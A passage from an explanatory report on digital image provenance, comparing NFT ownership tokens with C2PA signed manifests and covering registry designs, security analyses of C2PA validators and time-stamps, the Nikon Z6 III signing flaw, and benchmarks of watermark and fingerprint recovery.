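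Conflicting manifests are harder to discover than conflicting tokens. Ana's and Ben's tokens are both on a public ledger, where a marketplace or a researcher can find and compare them, as Das and colleagues did on a large scale. Manifests are scattered among individual files, so someone who comes across Ben's lighthouse sees one record that passes every check and has no reason to think that another exists. A picture can have more than one provenance record, but viewers need a way to find out that the records disagree, and C2PA leaves this to optional repositories.

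## Designs that join tokens to manifests

Several researchers and companies have tried to combine tokens and manifests so that a picture has both a public ledger entry and signed evidence of how it was made.

Balan, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), from the University of Surrey and Adobe, worked out one such design in detail in *EKILA*. They mainly wanted artists to get paid when AI developers train models on their images. They also wanted to prevent copy-minting, which they thought was possible because records of ownership and records of creation "are not coupled in NFTs".

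### How EKILA links the records

EKILA connects an NFT, the manifest inside the image file and a "Rights contract", a smart contract through which the artist sells licences. Balan and colleagues call this the ownership, rights and attribution triangle. If Ana used it for a drawing, the process would go like this:

1. Her software makes a manifest that describes how she created the drawing.
2. It adds the blockchain address from which she will mint the token, and signs the manifest.
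3. She mints the token.
4. She transfers the token to her Rights contract.
5. The Rights contract stores the manifest's identifier.
6. She sells licences, each of which is a separate token from the Rights contract.

The manifest can also name the exact token by its blockchain, contract and number. Ana has to either know the number before she signs or add an update manifest afterwards.

| Link | What it helps with | What remains open |
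|---|---|---|
| The manifest contains a hash of the drawing | Integrity: if someone swaps the file behind the token, Ana's manifest won't match the new picture | The new file may have its own manifest |
| The Rights contract stores the manifest's identifier | Integrity: a new manifest should have a different identifier | The identifier isn't a hash, so a dishonest signer could reuse it |
| The manifest names the token | Reachability: someone with the file can find the token | A platform may remove the manifest |
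| The manifest names the minting wallet | Uniqueness: a stranger who mints Ana's file will have a different wallet | The stranger may remove the manifest |

None of these links checks whether Ana made the drawing, so accuracy still depends on her and her software. The token still relies on an ordinary link to the file.

For the wallet check, Balan and colleagues describe comparing the wallet in the manifest with the token's owner, but after step 4 the owner is the Rights contract. A buyer would have to get Ana's wallet address from that contract or look up the original minting transaction. The check also wouldn't stop Ana from minting the drawing twice, because both tokens would come from her wallet. A buyer could spot the second token only if the manifest identified the first one exactly.

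### A copy-minter with his own manifest

If Ben mints Ana's signed file unchanged, the manifest still names her wallet, so a marketplace that reads the manifest can see that the wallet doesn't match his.

If he removes the manifest and mints only the picture, the marketplace has no wallet to compare, and his token looks like those of the many honest artists who have never used C2PA. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a missing manifest as evidence neither for nor against the seller, which is the only fair approach while most pictures don't have one.

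Ben can also strip the original manifest and sign a new one that names his own wallet. If he then mints from that wallet and stores the new manifest's identifier in a Rights contract he has set up, every link in his triangle matches. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists this kind of stripping and re-signing among the known weaknesses of C2PA. EKILA's wallet check therefore catches only someone who mints a copy and leaves the original manifest in place.

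A buyer would have to find out that Ana's version exists to notice that Ben's is a copy. Comparing hashes wouldn't work, because removing the manifest changes the file's bytes. The buyer would need to compute a fingerprint of the picture, search an index that includes Ana's drawing, retrieve her manifest, and compare its wallet and timestamp with Ben's.

Few buyers could do this, and a smart contract can't inspect an image, so the marketplace would have to do it, preferably before listing the token. Balan and colleagues mention that a database could recover a removed manifest, but their protection against copy-minting doesn't include such a search.

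Their experiments didn't test that protection either. They measured how well fingerprints could match AI-generated pictures to similar training images in order to divide up royalties. In a search of 10 million images, the top match was correct 83% of the time, compared with 56% for CLIP, a general-purpose image model. Crowd workers decided which pictures looked alike.

### Adobe's wallet link for NFT sellers

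Adobe had already released a simpler wallet check in October 2021. PetaPixel's *Photoshop to Add ‘Prepare as NFT’ to Save Options* (2021) and The Block's *Adobe partners with OpenSea and other NFT marketplaces to display content credentials* describe the launch. Photoshop users could connect a crypto wallet, and the program would include the wallet's address in the picture's manifest. The marketplaces OpenSea, Rarible, KnownOrigin and SuperRare agreed to display the information. OpenSea would show a blue "match" button if the wallet in the manifest had minted the token.

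This design rightly left the comparison to the marketplace, so the buyer only had to look for the button. But Adobe's Andy Parsons overstated what the feature could show when he told The Block that it offered "valuable information about the true creator of a work of art". Adobe's help page, *Identity and provenance for NFTs*, says more carefully that buyers could learn more about whether the seller was the Photoshop user who exported the picture. Ben could open a copy of Ana's drawing in Photoshop, export it with his own wallet address and get a match. The button wouldn't show that he had started from an existing picture, though the full manifest might.

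In November 2026, after the NFT boom had ended, Adobe still had instructions for connecting a wallet in Photoshop, but they referred only to "supported" marketplaces without naming any. It is unclear how many marketplaces still make the comparison.

Adobe's newer Content Authenticity app lets creators link their social media accounts, and the instructions in *Connect accounts for creative attribution* don't mention wallets. Creators can also add a verified name, according to Adobe's *Customization of Content Credentials*. A verified name is more useful than a wallet address to a buyer who wants to know who Ana is, because anyone can create a new wallet.

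### A registry that searches by appearance

*DECORAIT* (Balan, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a registry that could run the search missing from EKILA. The registry was mainly meant to let artists record whether AI developers may train on their pictures.

To register a picture, the artist's computer calculates a fingerprint, a list of 256 numbers, and stores the manifest on IPFS. It sends the fingerprint and the manifest's content address to a smart contract, which records both in the blockchain's event log. Someone who later finds the picture without its manifest can compute a fingerprint, search for the closest entries and retrieve the manifest. A second AI model checks whether the closest entries match the picture.

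The blockchain was poorly suited to running the search. On a local test network, a contract took 295 seconds to search 12,500 pictures. Ordinary web services using the same kind of log searched 1 million in about 4 milliseconds, and Balan and colleagues recommended using the web services. Anyone could rebuild the index from the public log, but somebody would have to run the services and pay for them.

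Adding a picture also took a lot of gas. The researchers estimated 15 million per image, although a shorter fingerprint would reduce this. At November 2026 prices, the user would pay about $1.57, which an artist selling one drawing could afford. But an Ethereum block has room for only four such entries, so registering a million pictures would fill every block for about 35 days. A popular image generator therefore couldn't use the registry in this form.

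If Ana had registered her drawing, a marketplace could use DECORAIT to find her manifest before listing Ben's token. The search found the right entry for about 91% of altered pictures. However, the registry stores only the manifest's address on the blockchain, just as most NFTs store only the address of their artwork. If nobody pins the manifest on IPFS, it will disappear while the registry entry remains.

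### Registries in 2025 and 2026

Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, reviewed systems that manage rights in creative work, many of them on blockchains. They concluded that none yet fully covered authenticity, licensing and payment. Even EKILA left licence terms as free text, which software can't reliably interpret.

Some of the services they describe do part of what Ana's buyer would need:

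- Fox Verify, a licensing system on the Polygon blockchain, stores hashes and fingerprints and has a tool for looking up a picture's record. It also links publishers' keys to real-world identities. Its signed records use their own format instead of C2PA's.
- Story Protocol registers each work as an NFT and can link later versions to the original, but it doesn't verify a work's authenticity before accepting it.
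- Verisart checks artists' government-issued identity documents and registers certificates for their work on the Bitcoin blockchain.

Fox Verify comes closest to a searchable ledger of manifests, but a search there finds only work that someone has registered with it. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, found few databases of C2PA manifests outside the media files themselves.

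*The Birthmark Standard* (2026) describes a blockchain for photographs, run by a consortium so that news organisations don't have to rely on commercial platforms. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) outlines an earlier proposal by John Collomosse and Andy Parsons, in which an invisible watermark contains a short identifier and a ledger matches that identifier to the address of a manifest. The manifest includes a fingerprint of the picture, so software can detect a watermark that someone has copied from a different image.

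### What a shared ledger adds

A shared ledger would mainly help people find conflicting claims, since C2PA's time-stamps can already establish when a signature existed. If Ana and Ben both registered the lighthouse picture, a search could return both manifests in the order they arrived, and neither of them could secretly change the dates.

A ledger also doesn't depend on a single host. A company that runs a private registry could shut down or delete an entry, leaving its users with no other copy.

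The person who registers a picture first may not have made it. DECORAIT's contracts sort each fingerprint into the right group without checking who created the picture. If Ben registered Ana's drawing before she did, he could give AI developers permission to train on it and name his own wallet for the royalties. The ledger would then hold good evidence of when he registered the drawing, and a careless marketplace might treat Ana as the copyist.

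The tool that makes a picture could sometimes solve this. An image generator could register each picture before showing it to the user, so nobody outside the company could register it earlier. Birthmark relies on secure hardware to authenticate photographs, and that hardware could similarly connect the record to the camera. Ana has no such help with a hand-drawn picture, so she would have to register it before posting it online. People who run an image generator on their own computers could skip registration.

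A registry also has to decide what counts as the same picture. Hashes miss near-copies, while fingerprints sometimes match different pictures. Balan and colleagues illustrate this in *Content ARCs* with an older method, pHash, which produces fingerprints of 64 bits. If the values were evenly spread, the chance that at least two of *n* different pictures shared one would be approximately:

1 − e^(−n² / 2^65)

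The chance that any two pictures in the registry share a fingerprint by coincidence reaches about 50% at 5 billion pictures, though a particular new picture would have only about a 1 in 3.7 billion chance of matching one of them. These figures assume that fingerprints are evenly spread. In practice, similar pictures have similar fingerprints, so false matches are more common than this calculation suggests. Newer methods that use AI models perform better, but many are proprietary, and standards bodies struggle to keep up with them.

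The registries are also separate. Ben could register on a blockchain that Ana doesn't use, and a marketplace would have to search both to find the conflict. Balan and colleagues consider one central global registry impractical and suggest a federation of registries that can be searched from one place. They also note that concerns about capacity push many projects towards private blockchains. Somebody then has to run the blockchain and take responsibility for it, so it loses much of the independence that made a ledger attractive.

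### What a wallet address reveals

Putting a wallet address in a manifest reduces privacy in a way that a verified name alone doesn't. A public blockchain shows all of an address's transactions, so anyone who reads Ana's manifest could see what else that wallet has bought, sold and received. If the manifest also contains her name or social media accounts, it connects her identity to that history.

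The World Privacy Forum describes wallet links among the ways C2PA connects to other systems. It warns about identity data in general, including the risk that people could use long-lived identifiers to connect records from different places. A wallet address is a clear example, because the records it connects are public and permanent.

Ana couldn't easily undo the link. Adobe warns that disconnecting a wallet affects only future exports, so the address stays in files she has already exported. C2PA lets later software redact some statements, but the World Privacy Forum cites C2PA's warning that a search by watermark or fingerprint may still find an earlier, unredacted manifest. A buyer who uses the registry to find Ana's original manifest could therefore also see details she had tried to remove.

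*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* warns that comparing fingerprints openly can also reveal that two manifests share a provenance record, even if their owners didn't want anyone to know. Birthmark would publish cryptographic hashes without identifying the camera, which is better for privacy, but hashes alone can't match a picture that a platform has recompressed.

Ana could protect herself by using a new wallet for each drawing. A marketplace could still confirm that the wallet in the manifest had minted the token, but a buyer who knew her usual address would no longer recognise her.

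## What security analysis of signed manifests found

Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and ten colleagues, one of whom works for the US National Security Agency, published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in April 2026 and revised it in June. They tested how well C2PA's rules work in practice by examining version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. They concluded that C2PA does not yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable use.

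The team did not start out neutral. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, a page that sets out the project's plans, already states that the specification "contains existing vulnerabilities", though it promises to help fix them. One co-author, the image-forensics specialist Neal Krawetz, has published evaluations of C2PA since 2021. But readers can check several of the findings against C2PA's own rules, and a fault in a Nikon camera demonstrated the most serious one in practice.

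### Five goals, two of them C2PA's own

The researchers judged C2PA against five security goals. They took two from C2PA and added three that they consider essential.

| Goal | Who set it | What it means in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident claims | C2PA | A validator can tell if someone changed the signed statements |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | A validator can tell if someone changed the parts of the file that the hash covers |
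| Strong file integrity | The researchers | A validator can tell if someone changed any part of the file |
| Time-stamp agreement | The researchers | The signer and the validator have the same trusted time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Different validators give the same result for the same file |

The researchers set these goals themselves, so C2PA broke no promise by missing them. It openly allows software to leave parts of a file out of the hash, and it lets validators use different trust lists. The goal of time-stamp agreement is harder to dismiss as only the researchers' own, because C2PA states in its security document that it relies on trusted time-stamps "to ensure the correctness of signing and revocation processes".

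### What a formal analysis can prove

In a formal analysis, researchers model a system as an exchange of messages and work out what an attacker could do with them. They write down what each honest party sends and checks, and typically assume that the attacker can read, block, alter and replay messages but can't break the cryptography.

Golaszewski and colleagues used a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which takes what one party has seen and finds every essentially different history that could have led to it. If the parties agree on a value in all of these histories, the researchers have proved that agreement within their model. A history in which the parties disagree describes a possible attack.

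Suppose a validator receives Ana's lighthouse picture with a valid signature from the company behind the image generator. If the company has kept its key secret, its software must have signed exactly the statements in the picture's manifest. UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), which announces a lecture by Golaszewski and Krawetz, confirms that the models showed strong agreement on the statements in a manifest, but not on the time-stamp.

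The company's signature can't cover the time-stamp, because the time-stamping service certifies a signature that already exists. The service also doesn't need to identify the requester. Ben could take a signature that the company made in March, obtain a new time-stamp for it in May, and replace the old time-stamp with the new one. Both time-stamps are genuine, and a validator that receives only the second can't detect that the company had obtained an earlier one.

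An honest time-stamping service certifies only the present moment, so Ben can make a signature look newer than it is but not older. Anyone who has both copies can rely on the earlier date. The later date causes problems when only the altered copy is available, or when a dispute depends on who signed first, as in C2PA's example of the two videos of civil unrest. Ben could also wait until the company's certificate had expired before getting the new time-stamp. Validators would then have to reject the manifest under C2PA's rules, because its trusted time-stamp would fall outside the certificate's lifetime.

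Version 2.3 of the specification also allows later software to store time-stamps for an earlier manifest. If a validator has to use these and finds several, it tries them until one passes, which may not be the earliest valid one. Requiring validators to choose the earliest valid time-stamp would remove much of the ambiguity.

### Why validators accept revoked certificates

Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators can follow C2PA's rules and still accept manifests signed with certificates known to be compromised. They count this as a failure of all five goals, because someone with a stolen key can sign any statement about any file.

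In February, the lecture announcement still described C2PA as making statements tamper-evident. The two verdicts are compatible because a signature exposes changes only while the rightful signer alone can use the key. If a thief uses the key and validators accept it, the signature no longer protects anyone.

Signing software can store proof in a manifest that its certificate is in good standing, but that proof can't reflect a theft or fault discovered a week later. An online check with the certificate authority could reveal the problem, but validators may skip it. If the authority offers no way to check, the validator must treat the certificate as good. C2PA also bars signing software from using the main alternative, a downloadable list of every certificate an authority has revoked, because such lists can be very long.

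C2PA made the online revocation check optional to protect viewers' privacy, but checking a picture can expose its viewer in other ways. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) describes the UMBC team's evidence that websites checking uploaded pictures receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's network address and the time of the check. Even software that ran on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session. Skipping the revocation check therefore protects privacy less than C2PA's reasoning suggests.

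### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon released version 2.00 of the software for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. According to Nikon, photographers could request a certificate through its cloud service and load it onto the camera, which would then sign their photos.

About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack had made his camera sign a picture it had not taken, without breaking its cryptography. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that he used the multiple-exposure mode, which blends two shots into one. The first shot came from another Z6 III that had no certificate, and showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" The certified camera added only a black frame, taken with the lens cap on, and signed the result. The picture passed the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe and others founded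 to promote this kind of provenance.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and issued an apology, which Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces. In an account published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack describes how he then converted a picture made with Google's Gemini, of a pug flying a passenger jet, into Nikon's raw format, and his camera signed that too. His first test had used a photo of a screenshot, but this one used a digital copy of the image. The pug came out in two tones only because his conversion software was still crude.

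The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing photos as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud. Around 19 September, Nikon told customers by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that photos signed with them no longer counted as proof of provenance. By 22 September, when PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) appeared, validators that checked for revocation were rejecting Horshack's images. The revocation therefore took effect within 26 days of the software's release.

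The revocation made little practical difference at first, because the available validators didn't check for it unless the user changed a setting. They continued to accept the pug image, and Nikon had no control over them. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon also switched off signature checking on its own website, for all its cameras. Few fake photos had probably resulted, in heise's view, because the technology was still rare.

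Invalidating a copied NFT is harder than withdrawing trust from a photo signed by a faulty camera. Marketplaces hid Ripps's copied ape NFTs, but ERC-721 has no way for an authority to mark a token as invalid. C2PA has a way to withdraw trust from a signer, but validators may ignore the withdrawal.

### One file, several results

In late September 2025, Nikon's own site would not check the pug image, a validator with default settings accepted it, and a validator set to check for revocation rejected it.

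Golaszewski and colleagues found similar inconsistencies among validators that conform to C2PA's rules. In their lecture announcement, they attribute the inconsistencies to several features of version 2.2. Manifests didn't state which version of the specification they followed, and the rules for finding a file's current manifest were unclear. Validators could also ignore malformed fields, and the specification was long and made several critical features optional.

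Validators can still produce different results under version 2.3. A validator has to support only one version of the specification, and it may ignore unfamiliar elements from other versions and process the rest. An older validator could therefore approve a manifest without reading a statement that a newer one would show to the user.

Some disagreement between validators is deliberate, since a newsroom may want to trust signers that the public has never heard of. Viewers can understand a disagreement caused by validators trusting different companies much more easily than one caused by a validator silently skipping a check.

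### What the hash leaves out

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that exclusion ranges, the parts of a file that the hash skips, allow changes that validators can't detect. If software leaves a photo's ordinary metadata out of the hash, Ben can change the recorded location just as he could change the author field of Ana's JPEG. A viewer who saw the false location beside a valid signature would naturally assume the signature covered it.

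The researchers found a related gap in Google's Pixel 10 phone, which complied with the specification but in its first version left important metadata out of its signed claims. The missing metadata included EXIF data, the standard fields in which cameras record details such as when and where a photo was taken.

Strong file integrity would close the gap, but an archivist who corrected a caption would then invalidate the manifest, just as a forger would. A simpler fix would be for cameras to copy the most important details into signed statements, which C2PA already allows, and for applications to show clearly which details the signer vouches for.

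### When a certificate expires

McCollum reports that the UMBC team showed signed content can stop validating within a year even when nobody has changed the file. Under C2PA's expiry rule, this can happen to any manifest without a trusted time-stamp.

This resembles what happens to an NFT when its image server closes. In both cases, the link between the record and the picture breaks over time, without any tampering.

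| | NFT whose image server has closed | Manifest whose certificate has expired |
|---|---|---|
| What survives | The token, and any copies of the picture that people saved | The picture, the manifest and the signature |
| What fails | The link from the token to the picture | The validator's acceptance of the manifest |
| How to prevent it | Somebody keeps paying for the server or for pinning | The signer obtains one trusted time-stamp in time |
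| How to repair it | Anyone with a copy can restore it if the token has a content address | A new signer can vouch for the picture, but can't renew the old signature |

This problem is much easier to prevent for manifests. A time-stamp needs no ongoing payments, and under C2PA's rules it stays valid even after the time-stamping service's certificate expires. Buyers of Nifty Gateway's older tokens, by contrast, depend on a closed marketplace to keep a server running indefinitely.

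A missing time-stamp is harder to fix than a file missing from IPFS, because the signature had to be time-stamped before its certificate expired. A museum that found Ana's picture in 2035 could sign a statement that the old signature looked genuine, but later viewers would then have to trust the museum.

C2PA also puts a lot of trust in time-stamping services. It doesn't require anyone to check whether a service's certificate has been revoked, so someone who stole the service's key might be able to backdate signatures.

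The human-rights group WITNESS worries that long provenance histories could help someone build a profile of a journalist or activist over many years. McCollum points out that expiry has one accidental benefit here, since records that stop validating would make such profiles less reliable.

### Certification without technical review

Certification may not catch faults like these. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the conformance programme certified products without a technical review or defined requirements. C2PA had listed the Pixel 10 at the highest level of assurance, although the phone's first version left out the metadata that the researchers considered important.

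The finding concerns version 0.1, and the programme may improve. After the Nikon case, heise online proposed that the companies behind the standard test one another's new camera software for such gaps, even if this delayed a launch. An outside tester might well have tried the multiple-exposure mode.

### What C2PA and Google changed

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Their most specific complaint about the phone was missing metadata, so that is most likely what improved. Several changes listed in the specification's version history correspond to problems the study found.

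| Problem | Change in version 2.3 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests didn't state which version they followed | Signing software can state it | It doesn't have to |
| Validators used different trust lists | Software that checks an earlier picture can record which list it used | Different lists can still give different results |
| Validators accepted revoked certificates | C2PA clarified how to handle answers from certificate authorities | The online check is still optional |
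| Metadata could change outside the hash | C2PA allowed exclusions in its other main hashing method too | The gap is wider than before |
| Manifests could have competing time-stamps | None listed | Anyone can still obtain a new time-stamp for an old signature |

Neither C2PA nor its members appear to have published a direct reply to the study. The coalition anticipated some of the criticism in its security document, where it accepts that the specification may contain mistakes and describes an attacker who feeds false data to a camera's processor so that the camera signs a fake image. Horshack did something similar with a memory card and an ordinary menu option.

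C2PA could fairly attribute the Nikon fault to one company's camera rather than to the specification. But C2PA's rules also allowed validators to accept revoked certificates by default, as they did in the weeks afterwards, and version 2.3 still allows this.

### A valid signature on a false statement

Better engineering could fix most of these faults. Validators could check for revocation by default, and cameras could sign the details that viewers are likely to rely on. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could bar unsigned pictures from the multiple-exposure mode, or stop signing photos taken in that mode. But no fix to the signing process would ensure that signed statements are true.

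Under C2PA's trust model, viewers are supposed to use the signer's identity, among other signals, to decide whether to believe a manifest. National cybersecurity agencies acknowledge in joint guidance that C2PA can't stop legitimate signers from signing misleading statements, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*.

Even a perfectly secure camera could photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen. heise online considers this a weak objection because provenance also includes who took a photo, where and when. Few people would believe a signed photo of the US president published by an unknown person in a small German town, but they would have more reason to believe one that an agency photographer took outside the White House.

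That is sensible advice, but it relies mostly on the photographer's reputation. The signature makes it harder for other people to pass off their pictures as the photographer's. It helps much less with pictures from strangers, which are most of what people see online.

The same limit applies to labels on AI-generated images. A company that signs its generator's output usually has no reason to hide that a picture came from AI, but someone who wants to pass it off as a photograph does. That person can look for another device or program that will sign the picture, as Horshack did with his image of a pug.

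## How well a lost manifest can be recovered from the image

If Ana's lighthouse picture has lost its manifest, an invisible watermark or a fingerprint may still lead a viewer to a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA calls both of these soft bindings. They can survive changes to the image after which the hash in a hard binding would no longer match.

A soft binding only points to the manifest. Somebody has to keep the manifest in an online repository, much as somebody has to keep an NFT's picture online. A search for the manifest can also return the wrong one.

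### From a picture to a stored manifest

Suppose the company behind Ana's image generator watermarks every picture and keeps copies of its manifests. Ana's friend sees the lighthouse on a social media site that has removed the manifest. A browser that supports soft bindings could recover it like this:

1. The browser reads the identifier in the watermark or computes the picture's fingerprint.
2. It sends that value to a repository, along with the name of the watermarking or fingerprinting method.
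3. The repository returns the identifiers of any matching manifests.
4. The browser downloads one of those manifests and checks its signature.
5. The browser, or the friend, decides whether the manifest belongs to this picture.

C2PA publishes a standard web interface for looking up lost manifests. In version 2.2, a search can return no matches, one or several, with a default limit of ten. A browser that can't read the watermark can upload the whole picture for the repository to search, but the repository's operator then learns what the user is looking at. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a similar service. Software extracts an identifier with TrustMark, an openly licensed watermarking method, and then queries Adobe's store for the matching manifests.

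The browser also has to search the right repository. C2PA's examples include software that automatically searches the repositories of major news organisations, and a directory service that matches watermarks with repositories. A directory makes searching easier, but it also has to stay online.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) counted 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints on C2PA's list of approved methods in September 2026. Only one of the fingerprints, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), was an open standard that covered several kinds of media. A browser that supports only a few of these methods will miss manifests that depend on the others.

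| | NFT with a plain web link | Manifest found through a soft binding |
|---|---|---|
| What the person starts with | The token | The picture |
| What someone else has to store | The picture | The manifest |
| What the person loses if the host closes | The picture | The account of where the picture came from |
| How the person can detect a wrong result | Usually no way to check | The hash, if the image data is unchanged |

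The last row matters most for the browser's final decision. If the social media site removed the manifest but didn't change the image data, the picture still matches the hash in the recovered manifest, which is strong evidence that the two belong together. If the site also compressed the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the browser has to rely on the watermark or fingerprint.

Like Collomosse and Parsons, C2PA also suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest to expose copied watermarks. But fingerprints detect edits poorly. When Kazempourradi and colleagues altered up to a quarter of the area of registered pictures, the best fingerprint they report still ranked the right original first for 97.9% of the 6,000 altered pictures. If someone painted a shipwreck into Ana's scene, a search might well return her manifest without any sign of the change. Comparing the altered picture with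 the original could reveal the shipwreck, but only if the repository had stored the original as well as the manifest.

### Reading an identifier from a watermark

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of soft bindings so far, covering images, audio and video. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software and so has an interest in the field. They report that the company did not develop any of the methods they tested and has no commercial ties to the people who did. They published their code and results.

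The benchmark tested watermarks on 85 images, using 25 combinations of method and strength, and altered the images in 14 ordinary ways, such as compressing, shrinking, blurring and cropping them. The methods that met its minimum standard survived everything except cropping. After a crop that kept 70% of each side, or about half the picture, TrustMark's decoder read only about 60% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Another method, Watermark Anything, still read 96% of the bits correctly after a crop that kept half of each side.

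Reading most of the bits isn't always enough to find a manifest. PixelSeal, the method with the best overall balance of quality, robustness and speed, recovered 98.8% of its bits after typical JPEG compression at the researchers' preferred setting, but all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the images. Recovering 98.8% of the bits is ample for confirming that an image carries a known identifier. But a browser that finds an unfamiliar picture has no known identifier to compare, and an exact search for an identifier with three wrong bits won't find a match.

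TrustMark solves this by adding extra bits that let the decoder correct errors. After the same compression, its Q variant at default strength returned the exact identifier for every image. But error correction can also cause false detections. The decoder reads a string of bits from any picture, and the string from an unmarked picture is sometimes close enough to a valid codeword, by chance, that the decoder "corrects" it into one. When the researchers tested four versions of each unmarked image, the detector reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant.

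These false detections would rarely lead to someone else's manifest. TrustMark's identifier has 61 bits, which allows about 2.3 × 10^18 values. If the false identifiers are spread evenly, the chance that a given one matches an entry in a repository of 10 million is about 1 in 230 billion. False detections are a danger mainly when software reports a watermark, or labels a picture as AI-generated, before looking up the identifier.

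A repository could tolerate a few wrong bits by searching for the closest identifier, but it would have to set a strict limit on how many bits can differ. Under the benchmark's usual limit, a random string has up to a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given identifier, so a search through 10 million identifiers could produce as many as ten false matches on average. PixelSeal could use a much stricter limit, since it typically gets about 253 of its 256 bits right after compression.

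### Searching by fingerprint

Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, so an archive can register images it published years ago. But every search compares the picture with everything in the registry, and each comparison could produce a false match.

Kazempourradi and colleagues built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from online listings. They made 35 altered versions of each of 2,000 registered photographs and searched for the originals with 21 fingerprinting methods. They also searched with altered versions of unregistered photographs, and used half of these to set each method's threshold for declaring a match. At the main setting, the chance of wrongly matching an unregistered picture to a given registered one was one in ten million.

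| Method | Altered copies correctly identified | Can a commercial service use it as released? |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 75.5% | No, because its training data was for non-commercial use |
| SSCD, a model trained to detect copies | 71.2% | No, for the same reason |
| DINOv2-B, a general-purpose image model | 65.0% | Yes |
| PDQ, a traditional fingerprint from Meta | 49.5% | Yes |
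| ISCC, in its standard 64-bit form | 42.7% | Yes |

All the methods worked well after compression and resizing, but the traditional fingerprints failed when the shape of the picture changed. After a crop that kept 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the right original first and ISCC did so 12% of the time, compared with 91% for a smaller version of DINOv2.

The search methods usually failed to find a picture placed inside another picture. When the researchers put photographs in a template that looked like a screenshot, the best method found 18% of the originals, and the best one available for commercial use found 4%. If Ben's screenshot includes the app's buttons and somebody else's comments around the lighthouse, a search for the whole image will probably fail. He or the viewer would first have to crop the screenshot to just the picture.

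Whether an image matches can also depend on the processor that computes its fingerprint. Two older fingerprinting methods gave different values for identical files on two types of processor. With one of them, 23 of 200 images no longer matched themselves. A repository that computes fingerprints on its own servers and accepts searches with fingerprints computed on phones should avoid such methods.

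Kazempourradi and colleagues also warn against publishing detailed fingerprints in manifests, where anyone can read them. They trained a model to turn fingerprints back into thumbnails in which the colours, layout and type of object were often recognisable. A repository can keep the full fingerprint private and publish a version scrambled with a secret key.

### False matches in a large registry

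A false-match rate of one in ten million sounds negligible, but it applies to a single comparison. If a registry contains 10 million pictures, one search makes 10 million comparisons:

expected false matches = 10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

| Pictures in the registry | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one, if independent |
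|---|---|---|
| 98,985 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The first row agrees fairly well with the researchers' measurements. In 26,820 searches for unregistered pictures that they had not used to set the thresholds, PDQ produced a false match 1.0% of the time and the smaller DINOv2 model 0.7%.

The comparisons aren't independent, because registries contain groups of similar pictures. A search that wrongly matches one picture in a group is likely to match the others too. The average number of false matches per search would stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer searches, so the chance of getting at least one in a given search would be below 63%.

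This problem mainly affects pictures with no manifest in the registry, which is most pictures online. If Ana's lighthouse is registered, her manifest will usually rank above any false match. But any match for an unregistered picture is false, so a stranger's holiday photo could get the label of somebody else's AI-generated picture.

A larger registry needs a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false match at or below 1% with 10 million pictures, the false-match rate per comparison would have to be about one in a billion. The benchmark had too little data to test a rate that low. At one in 100 million, the strictest rate the data allowed, the smaller DINOv2 model identified 57.1% of altered copies, down from 61.2%, and SSCD identified 69.7%, down from 71.2%. These losses are modest, but they might be larger at one in a billion.

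Near-duplicates lowered identification rates more than the choice of method did. Online shops often use the same artwork on many products, such as phone cases for different models. The researchers removed or grouped most of these near-duplicates before calculating their main results. When they left them in and counted each as a separate picture, no method identified more than 24% of altered copies, because the thresholds had to be strict enough to tell the near-duplicates apart.

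An image generator could create the same difficulty if it gave Ana four similar pictures of a lighthouse for one prompt, each with its own manifest. A fingerprint could match a copy to this group of pictures, but not reliably to the right one. That would be enough to label the copy as AI-generated, since all four manifests would record that, but it might not be enough to establish which version Ana had published.

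The researchers also tried a second check, which compared small details in the two pictures to see whether they lined up. Near-duplicates lined up too, so the check didn't increase the number of copies identified at the same false-match limit.

### Using watermarks and fingerprints together

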